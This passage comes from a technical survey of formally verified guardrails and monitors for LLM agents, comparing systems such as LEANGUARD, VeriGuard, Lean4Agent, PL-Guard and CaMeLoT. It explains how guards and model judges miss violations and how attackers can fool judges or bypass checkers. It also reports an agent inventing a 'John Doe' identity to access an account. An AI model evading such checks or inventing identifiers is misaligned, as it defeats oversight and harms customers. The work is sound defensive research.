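Direct medical attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests, stopped working altogether. Five other kinds, including ignoring a patient's allergy, still had success rates between 21.4% and 37.0%, because the agent could carry them out in its reply without calling a tool.

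Sankar and colleagues looked separately at customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judges only by the agent's reply. These succeeded in 41.0% of conversations without a guard and 30.2% with one. LEANGUARD doesn't examine replies, so this modest fall must be an indirect effect. Perhaps a blocked call sometimes changed what the agent wrote next. With the nine-billion-parameter model, nearly half of these attacks still worked.

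Limiting what an agent can read prevents one kind of harmful reply, since an agent can't reveal a record it has never seen. Only six of the 289 successful attacks involved leaked credentials or personal data. But 40 involved a false statement about the company's policy, which an agent can make without access to anything. The shop's rule against misleading messages is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

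The shop could make sending a message a tool call, so that every message had to pass through LEANGUARD. The policy would then need a rule for the text, but the rule the shop wants is `MessageOk` from the first section, which no program can evaluate. LEANGUARD could enforce a simpler rule if somebody wrote one, but its theorem doesn't help with writing it.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol

The Lean-Agent Protocol, proposed in April 2026, is a more ambitious design. This is the proposal for financial agents that contained the ambiguous rule about trades above 10% of capital. LEANGUARD proves its evaluator correct in advance and then runs it, whereas the protocol would require Lean's kernel to prove that each proposed trade complies with the firm's policies. Aristotle, an AI system built by Harmonic, would translate those policies into Lean.

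The proposal says that the kernel could check each trade in about five microseconds. This figure comes from AWS, which measured the average time that Cedar's compiled Lean model took to evaluate one test input, without involving the kernel. LEANGUARD's repair search offers a better comparison, since it produces a proof about a particular call. Checking one of those proofs took a median of 8 milliseconds, or 1,600 times as long. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice that delay, but it could matter in high-frequency trading, which the protocol's designers have in mind.

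They also expect Aristotle to use Lean's error messages to correct its translation mistakes. They cite Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025), which describes how the system solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In one draft proof, Aristotle confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, and it fixed the mistake while translating the argument into Lean.

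This example doesn't carry over to policies. Harmonic's staff had translated the Olympiad problem into Lean by hand, so Aristotle had a fixed and correct statement to prove, and Lean could reject any argument that failed to prove it. When the task is to translate a policy, Lean has no such statement to check the translation against, which is why it accepted both readings of the trading rule.

*Aristotle* reports that when the system writes its own intermediate statements, some are usually still wrong after it has responded to Lean's error messages. In mathematics this does little damage, because a wrong statement either can't be proved or doesn't help with the final proof. But if a policy is stated wrongly, the firm enforces the wrong rule.

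The protocol's designers recognize part of this problem, warning that the kernel will approve a forbidden action if Aristotle translates it as a permitted one. Their remedy is a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol. This should stop an attacker from evading a rule with a synonym, but it wouldn't settle whether the 10% limit applies to each trade or to the whole day. They also plan to run the agent's code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. A sandbox wouldn't stop a wrongly approved trade, because the firm would send that trade to the market.

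The proposal reports no experiments of its own, and points instead to Cedar and to Lean proofs about cryptocurrency exchanges. The first stage of its roadmap would compare the kernel's verdicts with those of human compliance reviewers to measure how accurately Aristotle translates policies. Until someone does this, the protocol is a plan for a system that hasn't been shown to work.

### VeriGuard

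*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does report experiments with a design between the other two. The system, developed at Google, uses Python instead of Lean. A language model turns a safety request into a short Python function and a list of conditions it must meet. It asks the user about anything ambiguous and tests the function, and then a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. All of this happens before the agent starts work. The finished function then checks each action without a new proof, as in LEANGUARD.

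On a benchmark of attacks against agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero. A model judge that was given the same policy but used no proofs did the same. However, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the judge.

Much of that advantage may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. Agents completed 63.3% of their tasks when it blocked a tool call and told them which rule the call had broken, and 44.6% when it blocked the call without an explanation, which is not far above the figure for the judge. Miculicich and colleagues report that the earlier steps of writing, clarifying and testing the function had reduced attacks to zero before they added formal verification. Verification may still catch mistakes that this benchmark doesn't contain, but the results don't show that it stopped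 any attacks.

Miculicich and colleagues say that a user must still check by hand that the conditions match the original request. VeriGuard also depends on a language model while the agent is running, to extract the Python function's arguments, such as an amount and a payment method, from the agent's instructions and output. LEANGUARD's adapter would take Silva's original payment method from the order database, but VeriGuard's model could take it from the conversation, where Silva might have named the wrong card.

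## What does a proof guarantee when a model supplies the facts?

VeriGuard's proofs cover a Python function, but a language model fills in the function's arguments while the agent runs. Many other systems make the same compromise, using a language model to decide individual facts, such as whether a customer agreed to something, and a program to combine them according to formal rules. This lets designers write rules about free text, which Lean can't interpret on its own.

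Suppose Chen Silva answers "fine, do that then" when the shop's agent offers a refund to the gift card. If the shop has no confirmation button, it could ask a model judge whether this reply is a confirmation. Using the definitions from the first section, the checker and its theorem might look like this:

```lean
def approve (judge : String → Bool)
    (s : Record) (c : Call) (reply : String) : Bool :=
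  check s c && judge reply

theorem approve_ok (Confirms : String → Prop) (judge : String → Bool)
    (judge_right : ∀ r, judge r = true → Confirms r)
    (s : Record) (c : Call) (reply : String) :
    approve judge s c reply = true → RefundOk s c ∧ Confirms reply := by
  intro h
  simp [approve] at h
  exact ⟨(check_correct s c).mp h.1, judge_right reply h.2⟩
```

Here `judge` stands for the language model, and `Confirms r` means that the reply r really is a confirmation. The proof assumes `judge_right`, the hypothesis that the judge never mistakes any other text for a confirmation. No current model meets that standard. A judge that is right 99% of the time still fails it, and the shop then can't use the theorem to conclude anything about `Confirms`.

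The proof still guarantees that an approved refund satisfies both rules if the judge is right about the reply. The chance of approving an unconfirmed refund is therefore no higher than the chance that the judge wrongly accepts a reply, which someone has to measure. The amount rule holds even if the judge is wrong. `RefundOk` follows from `check` alone, so this checker can't approve a refund above the order's total.

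In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) build the same dependence into a logic. Their reasoner prompts a model to verify each basic statement and, separately, to refute it. The model may do both, so they use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't make everything provable. They show that the rules of inference remain sound and complete relative to the model's answers. The proof requires each statement to keep the same truth value throughout, but a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. The reasoner therefore stores and reuses each answer, which makes the answers consistent but no more accurate.

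Other proofs have a similar limit. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a conversation checker that records which earlier statements each new one depends on. Its central lemma shows that the checker accepts a statement exactly when everything in the recorded chain of dependencies still stands. If the record omits a dependency, the checker can accept a statement after someone has withdrawn its real basis.

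### Lean4Agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) is the most developed version in Lean. It checks workflows, which are written plans that divide an agent's task into steps such as "find the bug", "fix it" and "verify the fix". A model carries out most of these steps. The paper's Lean library has three layers.

The first layer checks the workflow's structure, much as a compiler checks a program. In one faulty workflow, four searches run in parallel and save their results, but no step gathers them, so the next step tries to read variables it can't access. Lean can find this error without any assumption about the model.

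The second layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, which a language model writes from the step's English instructions. Lean then checks that every precondition follows from what earlier steps should have established. This requires an assumption called LLMExec. For a step s and the facts Π established so far, it is

`Π ⊨ pre(s) ⇒ ∃ Π′, Π′ = LLM(s, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ post(s)`

LLMExec plays the same role as `judge_right` but is weaker. The ∃ means only that the model *can* produce a result that meets the postcondition, not that it always will. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that models usually do well on short tasks. A workflow that passes is therefore a coherent plan, in which each step gets the information it needs if the earlier steps succeed. When a condition lacks a clear definition, Lean checks only that the variable exists and keeps an English description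 for later, much as `opaque` declared `Misleads` without defining it.

After the agent has run, the third layer checks whether the steps met their postconditions. Lean evaluates the conditions it can decide, such as whether a value has the required format. Python programs check conditions that need outside information, such as whether a web address works. A model judge handles the rest, such as whether there is enough evidence that a bug fix is comprehensive. Across the 12 workflows in the main experiments, Lean or another program could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions, and the other 158 needed the judge.

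Wang and colleagues also reviewed all 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 that misstated what the step required, nearly always by being too permissive. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

To test whether the second layer is useful, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark they randomly chose three workflows that passed and three that failed, then ran them with five models.

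| Task | Problems | Success with passing workflows | Success with failing workflows | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 50 | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points (10.00 to 19.60) |
| Questions about AI papers (ELAIP-Bench) | 100 | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points (5.66 to 13.07) |

The average difference is 11.94 percentage points, but with only three workflows on each side, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of it. The repairs are more convincing. In one failing workflow, the steps had no access to earlier steps' results. After Wang and colleagues restored that access, the workflow passed, and GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62%.

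A second tool, LeanEvolve, revises a workflow after a failed run and tries the same problem again. It solved a further 7.47% of the software problems on average. However, the revising model also saw the benchmark's test results, and a second attempt with that information would probably solve more problems even without Lean. The model got no such feedback on the paper questions. On 20 of these questions that agents had first answered wrongly, revisions guided by the third layer solved about 7 percentage points more than revisions by a model alone.

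These gains aren't evidence of a safety guarantee, because the experiments didn't measure harm. An agent could fix a bug while deleting somebody's files, and a better-organized workflow would also help an agent carry out a fraud. A guarantee also has to cover every run, and the agents still failed on about 42% of the software problems with workflows that had passed. In each of those runs, either a step missed its postcondition or meeting all the postconditions didn't produce a working fix.

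### How errors add up

Suppose a rule depends on four judged facts, and the judge is wrong about each one 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one fact is wrong is

`1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5%`

Lean4Agent's workflows contain 158 judged conditions, or about 13 per workflow. At the same error rate, a run that used all 13 would include at least one wrong judgment about a third of the time.

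A misjudged fact doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose the shop approves a request only if all four facts are true. When all four are true, any error causes a wrong refusal, so the shop refuses 11.5% of good requests. When exactly one is false, the shop wrongly approves the request only if the judge misses that fact and gets the other three right, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.03 × 0.97³). A rule that needs only one of the four facts to be true errs the other way and approves too many requests.

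Errors are rarely independent, because one model reading one conversation can misunderstand several things for the same reason. This correlation makes little difference to the worst case for four facts. If each has a 3% error rate, at least one is wrong 3% of the time if the errors always coincide and 12% of the time if they never do. Correlation matters much more when a designer relies on several judges to catch one another's mistakes. Three independent judges with a 3% error rate would all be wrong about once in 37,000 cases, but three judges that always make the same errors would all be wrong in 3% of cases. The same problem applies to ARc's redundant translations.

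Long conversations give errors more chances to occur. TemporalGuard, which Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled presented in July 2026, checks rules about the order of events in a conversation. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its rules as formulas in a past-time temporal logic, the same family as LEANGUARD's ONCE and SINCE. Its input is different, however. LEANGUARD reads a log of tool calls, whereas TemporalGuard first has to turn each message into propositions, such as "the agent promised a refund", before it can apply the logic. For the rule "p has happened at least once", a monitor updates one value after each turn t:

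`onceₜ = pₜ ∨ onceₜ₋₁`

The update is exact, but it also makes mistakes permanent. If the model wrongly reports p in one turn, the value stays true for the rest of the conversation. With a 1% chance of a false report per turn and independent errors, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is

`1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%`

Keeping this figure below 5% would require a false-report rate of about 0.1% per turn. The consequences of a false report depend on what p means. If p means "the agent insulted the customer", the monitor may interrupt a harmless conversation. If it means "the customer confirmed the refund", the shop may pay a refund that nobody confirmed. LEANGUARD avoids this risk by accepting confirmations only from a trusted screen, although its tests used simulated confirmations. A time limit on the rule would also help, since a mistaken report would eventually expire.

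The share of conversations with a false report can be far from 39.5% if the judge's errors are correlated. If the judge repeatedly misreads certain customers' English, fewer conversations have a false report, but the same customers suffer each time. In the extreme case, all the false reports fall in 1% of conversations. If no conversation has more than one, they affect 50%. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the logic can't express a limit on the false-alarm rate. Each formula describes a single conversation, and a rate has to be calculated over many.

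*Lumos* (2025) uses judged facts in formal tests of a model, where each question in a conversation depends on whether the model complied with the last one. In one example, a GPT-4o detector decides whether a reply is safe. Its answer helps determine the next question, so a mistake affects the rest of the test as well as the verdict on that reply.

### Keeping the judgments as probabilities

A yes-or-no answer hides how unsure the judge was. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, try to preserve that information. For each fact, such as "the request is harmful", they ask a model for a one-word answer and read the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False". The fact's probability is

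`p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))`

If the model gives "True" a probability of 6% and "False" 2%, then p is 0.75, even though the model gave the other 92% to other words. Because p measures only the model's preference between two words, it doesn't imply that three quarters of such judgments are correct.

ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities, then applies the policy's rules. For the shop, one rule might be that a reply is misleading if it promises a refund and the customer would expect the money on a credit card. If the model gives each fact a probability of 0.7, ProbLog multiplies them to get 0.49, because it treats separate facts as independent. That is just below PL-Guard's threshold of 0.5, so the rule wouldn't stop the reply. But the two facts may not be independent, because both concern the same reply. Even if each 0.7 is accurate, the true probability that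 both facts hold could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

PL-Guard acts on the single rule most likely to have been broken, because combining the probabilities for all the rules would raise too many alarms under a detailed policy. For example, ten independent rules at 7% each would give a 52% chance that at least one was broken. The drawback is that a reply can pass even when the combined risk is above 50%.

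Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. All the methods used the same version of Microsoft's Phi-3, and a separate model graded the answers.

| Method | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
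| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let the model help with one harmful prompt, compared with 12 for the judge, but it refused 36 harmless prompts, compared with 13. The results don't show whether the logic caused these differences, since a stricter judge might also have allowed fewer harmful answers and refused more harmless prompts. They also depend on the grader. The judge's rate of harmful answers was 38.5% instead of 6.0% when a simple program graded the answers by looking for phrases such as "I cannot".

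Increasing the number of judged facts from four to 16 reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and wrong refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%. Increasing it to 24 changed neither figure further. The improvement is surprising because more facts mean more chances for error, but narrow questions may be easier to answer than broad ones. The change in harmful answers amounts to only three prompts, so this is weak evidence.

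### How often judges are wrong

A model judge's error rate depends on the property and the text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety filters against written policies, including American lawyers' professional rules. The table shows the results for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail on conversations.

| Rules | Violations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | 68.3% | 4.3% |
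| California Bar | 72.0% | 4.0% |
| Florida Bar | 75.0% | 0.9% |

Microsoft's Azure Content Safety missed at least 98.9% of the violations of each set of rules. It is a general-purpose product and may do much better on the kinds of harm its developers had in mind. But a shop's rule against misleading messages is closer to a professional rule than to a ban on violent content.

A guard model's test results can also depend on whether the test conversations are synthetic or written by people. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how often guard models rate a random harmful conversation as riskier than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The guard models scored about 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. Testing only on synthetic conversations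 would not have revealed this gap.

Attackers make average error rates much less useful. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3% of fake confirmations. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), and can then reuse the wording that worked. The judge's error rate on that attacker's messages is then close to 100%, although its average on ordinary messages hasn't changed. Nikolaou and colleagues warn that attackers can also optimize text to fool a model judge.

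### What calibration can promise

Conformal prediction and a related method, risk control, can put a limit on one kind of error without assuming that the judge is good. Suppose the shop collects 99 messages that its staff consider misleading and has the judge give each one a suspicion score. It then holds back any new message that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 99. A new misleading message is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores low enough to slip through is at most

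`5 / (99 + 1) = 5%`

This works even if the judge assigns scores at random, but the shop would then hold back about 95% of its honest messages too.

The limit depends on the new misleading messages being exchangeable with the 99 examples, which means they look as if they all came from the same shuffled pile. Exchangeability fails if the shop updates its agent, customers start asking about different things, or an attacker chooses the inputs. It also fails if the agent rewrites each blocked message until one passes, because the rewriting selects for low scores. If the staff overlook subtle deceptions when they label messages, the limit covers only the obvious ones.

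Even when these assumptions hold, the 5% limit is an average, so the judge could catch every misleading message about delivery but miss a third of those about refunds. The limit also averages over the sets of examples the shop might have collected. With 99 examples, there is about a one in ten chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 8% of misleading messages. Each limit also applies to only one judge. If the shop uses four judges with a limit of 3% each, it can conclude only that the chance of at least one such error is at most 12%. Kekatos and colleagues describe this as a general gap, because certificates usually cover single components instead of the whole system.

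In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues use risk control to set the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. They found this simple method competitive with more complex statistical monitors. According to the newsletter article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, they kept false alarms below a chosen limit and caught as many unsafe outputs as they could within that limit. Limiting false alarms protects honest customers from interruptions. A shop worried about misleading messages needs to limit how many the monitor misses instead, and would have to accept however many false alarms that causes.

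### The case for the compromise

Despite these problems, separating the facts from the rules has advantages over asking one model for a verdict. Models become less accurate at applying rules about past events as the events get further apart and the number of rules grows, while a program applies such rules exactly. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the software workflows directly. Its scores averaged 3.3 for the three that passed Lean's checks and 5.7 for the three that failed, although the agents did better with the ones that passed. GPT-5.5 often missed cases where a step didn't have access to information it needed.

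The separation also makes mistakes easier to find. When an agent failed to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, Lean4Agent's third layer traced the problem to the "verify the fix" step, which had accepted the fix while tests were still failing. LeanEvolve changed that step's instructions, and the next attempt succeeded. If a model had given only a single verdict, a developer would have had to guess which part of the judgment was wrong.

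A reasoner can expose errors in the facts it is given by deriving their consequences. Allen and colleagues applied their reasoner to 228 statements about the safety of medicines, and it inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions between what the statements implied and what the model judged. One involved the inference that opioids aren't addictive. This method can't detect an error that the facts and the model's judgments share.

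In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) make these limits explicit. They build tool-calling agents from small programs and small language models, and label each part as either guaranteed by its code or measured by testing. They say that "verification" means checking conditions and testing, not proving the whole system correct. One condition is that any value a model extracts must appear in the source text. This would catch an invented card number but accept the Mastercard that Silva named in the chat.

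A program can catch that error if it tracks where each value came from. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, examines an agent's plan before the agent runs it. It labels every value by its source, with text extracted by a language model as the least trusted, and a value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. One of its rules is

`AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

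where AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source, and checking it requires no judgment about what the text means. The labels are cautious, so CaMeLoT sometimes blocks a safe plan. But if the shop trusted only its order database for refund destinations, a refund to the Mastercard would fail however convincingly Silva, or a model summarizing the conversation, described it as the original payment method.

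## What would a machine-checkable property checker need to do?

CaMeLoT's labels let a program reject the Mastercard without interpreting any text. The shop would still need exact rules, reliable records and a guarantee that every refund is checked. The table lists each requirement for a complete checker and a failure that could happen without it.

| Requirement | A failure it prevents |
|---|---|
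| A predicate with a stated domain | The amount rule compares a refund in euros with a total in dollars |
| Evidence the model can't write | The agent writes "the customer agreed", and the checker counts this as a confirmation |
| A decision procedure proved equivalent to the specification | A bug approves a second full refund that the rule forbids |
| A third verdict for "cannot tell" | The refund database is down, and the software assumes there were no earlier refunds |
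| No route around the checker | The agent issues a refund through a tool that nobody connected to the checker |
| Measured error for every step that interprets language | A judge misreads one customer in 20, and nobody notices |
| A record that ties each verdict to a policy version and its evidence | A customer disputes a refusal, and the shop can't tell which rule applied that day |
| Acceptable delay | The order changes while the checker is still working |

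A proof can't make up for a clause missing from the predicate. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested a Lean-checked gate for agents that work with files. The gate blocked no harmless actions, but it blocked only 67% of the injected unsafe actions, against a target of 95%. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The gate's log showed which clauses the predicates lacked, so a developer could add them.

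A checker can also lack the evidence it needs. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact test for this. Write τ and τ′ for any two histories, obs for the part of a history that the checker receives, and b for the right answer. The evidence is sufficient if

`obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)`

Suppose the shop's log records that a customer confirmed a refund but not which order it was for. If Silva confirmed a refund, the log is the same whether it was this refund or another, so no checker that relies on the log can give the right verdict in both cases. To avoid approving a refund that Silva didn't confirm, the checker has to return "unknown" or reject this refund even when Silva did confirm it.

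Ferrando also points out that a model's claim that someone approved an action isn't evidence of approval. *PACE* (2026) describes a system built on the same principle. Like CaMeLoT, it tracks where values came from, and it reads permissions only from a channel that the model's text can't reach. It also freezes the call before checking it, so the arguments can't change between the check and the action.

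Closing every route around the checker takes more than intercepting calls. Ferrando proves that blocking prevents all violations if four conditions hold:

1. Every action passes through the checker.
2. The checker handles actions one at a time, so that two full refunds can't both pass before either appears in the record.
3. It rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. When it rejects an action or fails, the action doesn't happen.

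An agent that can run code or browse the web may have routes to the payment system that nobody has listed, so the shop should also keep the payment password where only the checker can use it.

Developers seldom report how long their checks take. Of six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only one had a reported delay, given in milliseconds per rule. A slow check is a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because the evidence may be out of date by the time the checker approves the action.

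### A record that others can recheck

The idea of a verdict that others can recheck comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and strangers who send the computer a program must include a proof that the program obeys the policy. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The owner doesn't have to trust the senders or know how they found the proof. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking it is usually much quicker.

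*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to each of an agent's tool calls. In its example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000 and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 from a judge that both sides accepted in advance. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which makes a call only if the agent supplies a valid Lean proof that the call keeps to the contract. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the judge hasn't rated the hotel, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent then asks for a rating, and the judge gives the hotel a 5, which is too low.

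The Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let C be the contract's constraints, s the state of the world as the system records it, and v the part that the agent can see. D(s, s′) means that, according to a model of the tool, the call could lead from s to s′. Leaving out some details, the agent must prove

```
∀ s,  View(s) = v ∧ C(s)  ⇒  (∃ s′, D(s, s′)) ∧ (∀ s′, D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))
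```

Every possible result of the call must satisfy the contract, whatever the state that the agent can't see happens to be. The ∃ part requires the model to include at least one possible result for the call. Without it, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no results to check.

The proof also has to allow for changes while the agent is searching for it. The agent states how many of the Airlock's own control steps may happen before the call, and the proof must hold after any of them. If more steps pass, the request expires.

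Ciliberto and colleagues prove in Lean that the constraints then hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the models cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's own control steps keep to the contract, and that the Airlock's software runs as specified. They haven't yet tested whether agents can find such proofs fast enough to do useful work.

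The Airlock logs every accepted request with its proof, and both parties can read the log. For refunds, the shop only needs to store the request, the evidence, the policy version and the verdict, so that an auditor can run the same checker again. It would need to store proofs only for bulk-refund scripts. For private data, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes giving the auditor a short certificate to check without seeing all the data or repeating the whole computation.

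Rechecking has less value for judgments about language. A record can prove that a particular model, given a particular prompt, called a message honest, but not that the message was honest, and the same model may answer differently the next time. A good record therefore also lists its unproved assumptions. Koomullil's certificates list every one, for example that a model correctly recognized two sentences as paraphrases, so that readers can reject a certificate that relies on an assumption they don't accept.

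### The interface and the theorem

The requirements for the predicate, the decision procedure and the third verdict fit into one Lean type.

```lean
inductive Verdict where
  | allow | deny | cannotTell

structure Checker (Evidence Output : Type) where
  Domain : Evidence → Output → Prop
  Spec : Evidence → Output → Prop
  run : Evidence → Output → Verdict
  allow_iff : ∀ e o, run e o = .allow ↔ Domain e o ∧ Spec e o
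  deny_iff : ∀ e o, run e o = .deny ↔ Domain e o ∧ ¬ Spec e o
```

`Domain` defines which cases the checker covers, `Spec` is the rule, and `run` is the program. The last two fields are the theorems to prove, and Lean won't accept a `Checker` without them. Together they imply that the verdict is `cannotTell` exactly when a case falls outside the domain. LEANGUARD's equivalence theorem serves a similar purpose for rules about past events.

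For the amount rule, the evidence is the order's total and the sum of earlier refunds. Either lookup can fail, so both values have the type `Option Nat`, which holds a number or nothing.

```lean
structure OrderFacts where
  total : Option Nat       -- in cents; none if the lookup failed
  refunded : Option Nat    -- earlier refunds, in cents

def runRefund (e : OrderFacts) (c : Call) : Verdict :=
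  match e.total, e.refunded with
  | some t, some r => if r + c.amount ≤ t then .allow else .deny
  | _, _ => .cannotTell
```

The domain is every case in which both lookups succeeded, and the proofs only have to cover the four combinations of success and failure. For Silva's order of $989.70, the checker allows one full refund and then denies any further refund, even of one cent. If the refund database is down, the checker returns `cannotTell`, and the shop fails closed.

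For bulk-refund scripts, Rice's theorem means that each ↔ has to become a one-way arrow.

For the message rule, the shop can write `Spec` but has nothing to put in `run`. For clauses that no formula expresses, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest agreeing on an "expert", such as a named model with a fixed prompt, and treating its recorded verdict as the truth. The shop could define a misleading message as one that its chosen judge calls misleading. Both theorems would then be easy to prove, but they would show only that the shop sends messages its judge approves. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that testing is still needed to find out whether the judge is any good.

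### A bound on the violations that pass

A proved checker can still let a violation through in three ways. Some step may misread the output, the evidence may be wrong, or the action may bypass the checker. If none of these happens, the checker has seen the output, read it correctly and used the right facts. Since the action went ahead, the verdict was `allow`, and `allow_iff` guarantees that the output obeys the specification. Every violation that passes therefore involves at least one of the three failures, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances:

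```
P(violation passes) ≤ P(wrong interpretation) + P(wrong evidence) + P(bypass)
```

The bound holds even if the failures are not independent. The proved part adds nothing to the sum as long as its trusted base is correct, but a compiler bug, for example, would add a fourth term. The bound covers only violations of the formal specification, so the shop still has to test whether the specification states its policy correctly.

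Suppose one order record in 10,000 is wrong and one refund in 10,000 bypasses the checker. The refund amount is a numeric field, so the checker doesn't have to interpret anything, and at most 0.02% of refunds break the amount rule. Now suppose 2% of the agent's messages are misleading and the judge misses a tenth of those. Then 0.2% of all messages are misleading ones that the judge approves, which is ten times the bound for refunds. A better proof wouldn't reduce this rate, so the shop would have to improve the judge or the agent.

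As with any average error rate, an attacker who finds wording that fools the judge can make the first term much larger.

### How much testing the measured terms need

If a checker has error rate p and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs enough clean trials for this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1%:

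`0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,  so n ≥ 299`

Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no failures, and supporting one below 0.01% takes 29,956. If the shop allows for one failure, the 1% claim takes 473 trials.

To measure how often the judge misses misleading messages, staff have to test it on messages that are all misleading. If 2% of the agent's messages mislead, staff would have to read about 15,000 to find 299 misleading ones, and about 150,000 to find 2,995. They could write misleading messages themselves, but the deceptions they think of may not be the ones the agent produces. Rewording one message 299 times doesn't help much either, because the judge may treat all the versions alike. If the shop changes the judge's prompt after a failure, it needs new messages, because it has fitted the prompt to the old ones.

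Testing the bound's three terms separately takes more trials than testing the whole system at once. To show with 95% confidence overall that the terms total less than 1%, the shop could aim for a third of a percent each, which requires 1,227 trials per term without a failure. Testing the whole system would take 299 such trials, but the shop would have to repeat them all whenever any part changed. With the amount rule proved, the shop doesn't have to test the logic, and the numeric field removes the interpretation term. The shop still has to test the database and the routes around the checker.

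### What happens after a refusal

The shop also has to measure how many tasks its agent finishes. Dantas and colleagues recommend counting safe successes, meaning tasks that reach the right result without a violation.

The best-known result of this kind suggests that blocking forbidden actions does little to help models complete tasks safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from *τ-bench*. In one design the model only called its tools. In another it also acted as a planner and as a verifier that knew the policy and could reject an action. The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended in safe success. Sah and colleagues call the overhead of verification a "verifier tax". The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as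 many tokens.

The figures without a verifier put this result in a different light.

| Model and domain | Tasks completed, no verifier | Tasks completed, with verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
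| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero, and the verifier never lowered it. Dantas and colleagues say one of the field's main claims is that "enforcement reduces" safe success, but these results don't show a reduction.

The main violation was inventing identifiers. In one retail task without a verifier, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The verifier couldn't have stopped this call, because it was instructed to approve any tool that searches for a customer. An audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations across the three designs in the study. That means at least 81% of the conversations with the policy verifier had one, even if every conversation in the other two designs did. A high interception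 rate evidently didn't mean that few violations got through.

Sah and colleagues also report that agents almost never recovered from a safety rejection in retail, but for GPT-OSS-20B this rests on three cases. Across all conversations with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks with neither rejections nor tool errors, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both. After three rejections in a row, the system let the agent's last proposal through, but this happened in only 28 conversations and barely affected the results. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax as very low because it comes from one unreplicated study on one benchmark.

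Sah and colleagues suggest that a program should reject any identifier that doesn't appear in what the agent's tools have returned. This proposal is more useful to the shop than their headline figure. It applies the requirement for evidence the model can't write, and it would have stopped the search for John Doe.

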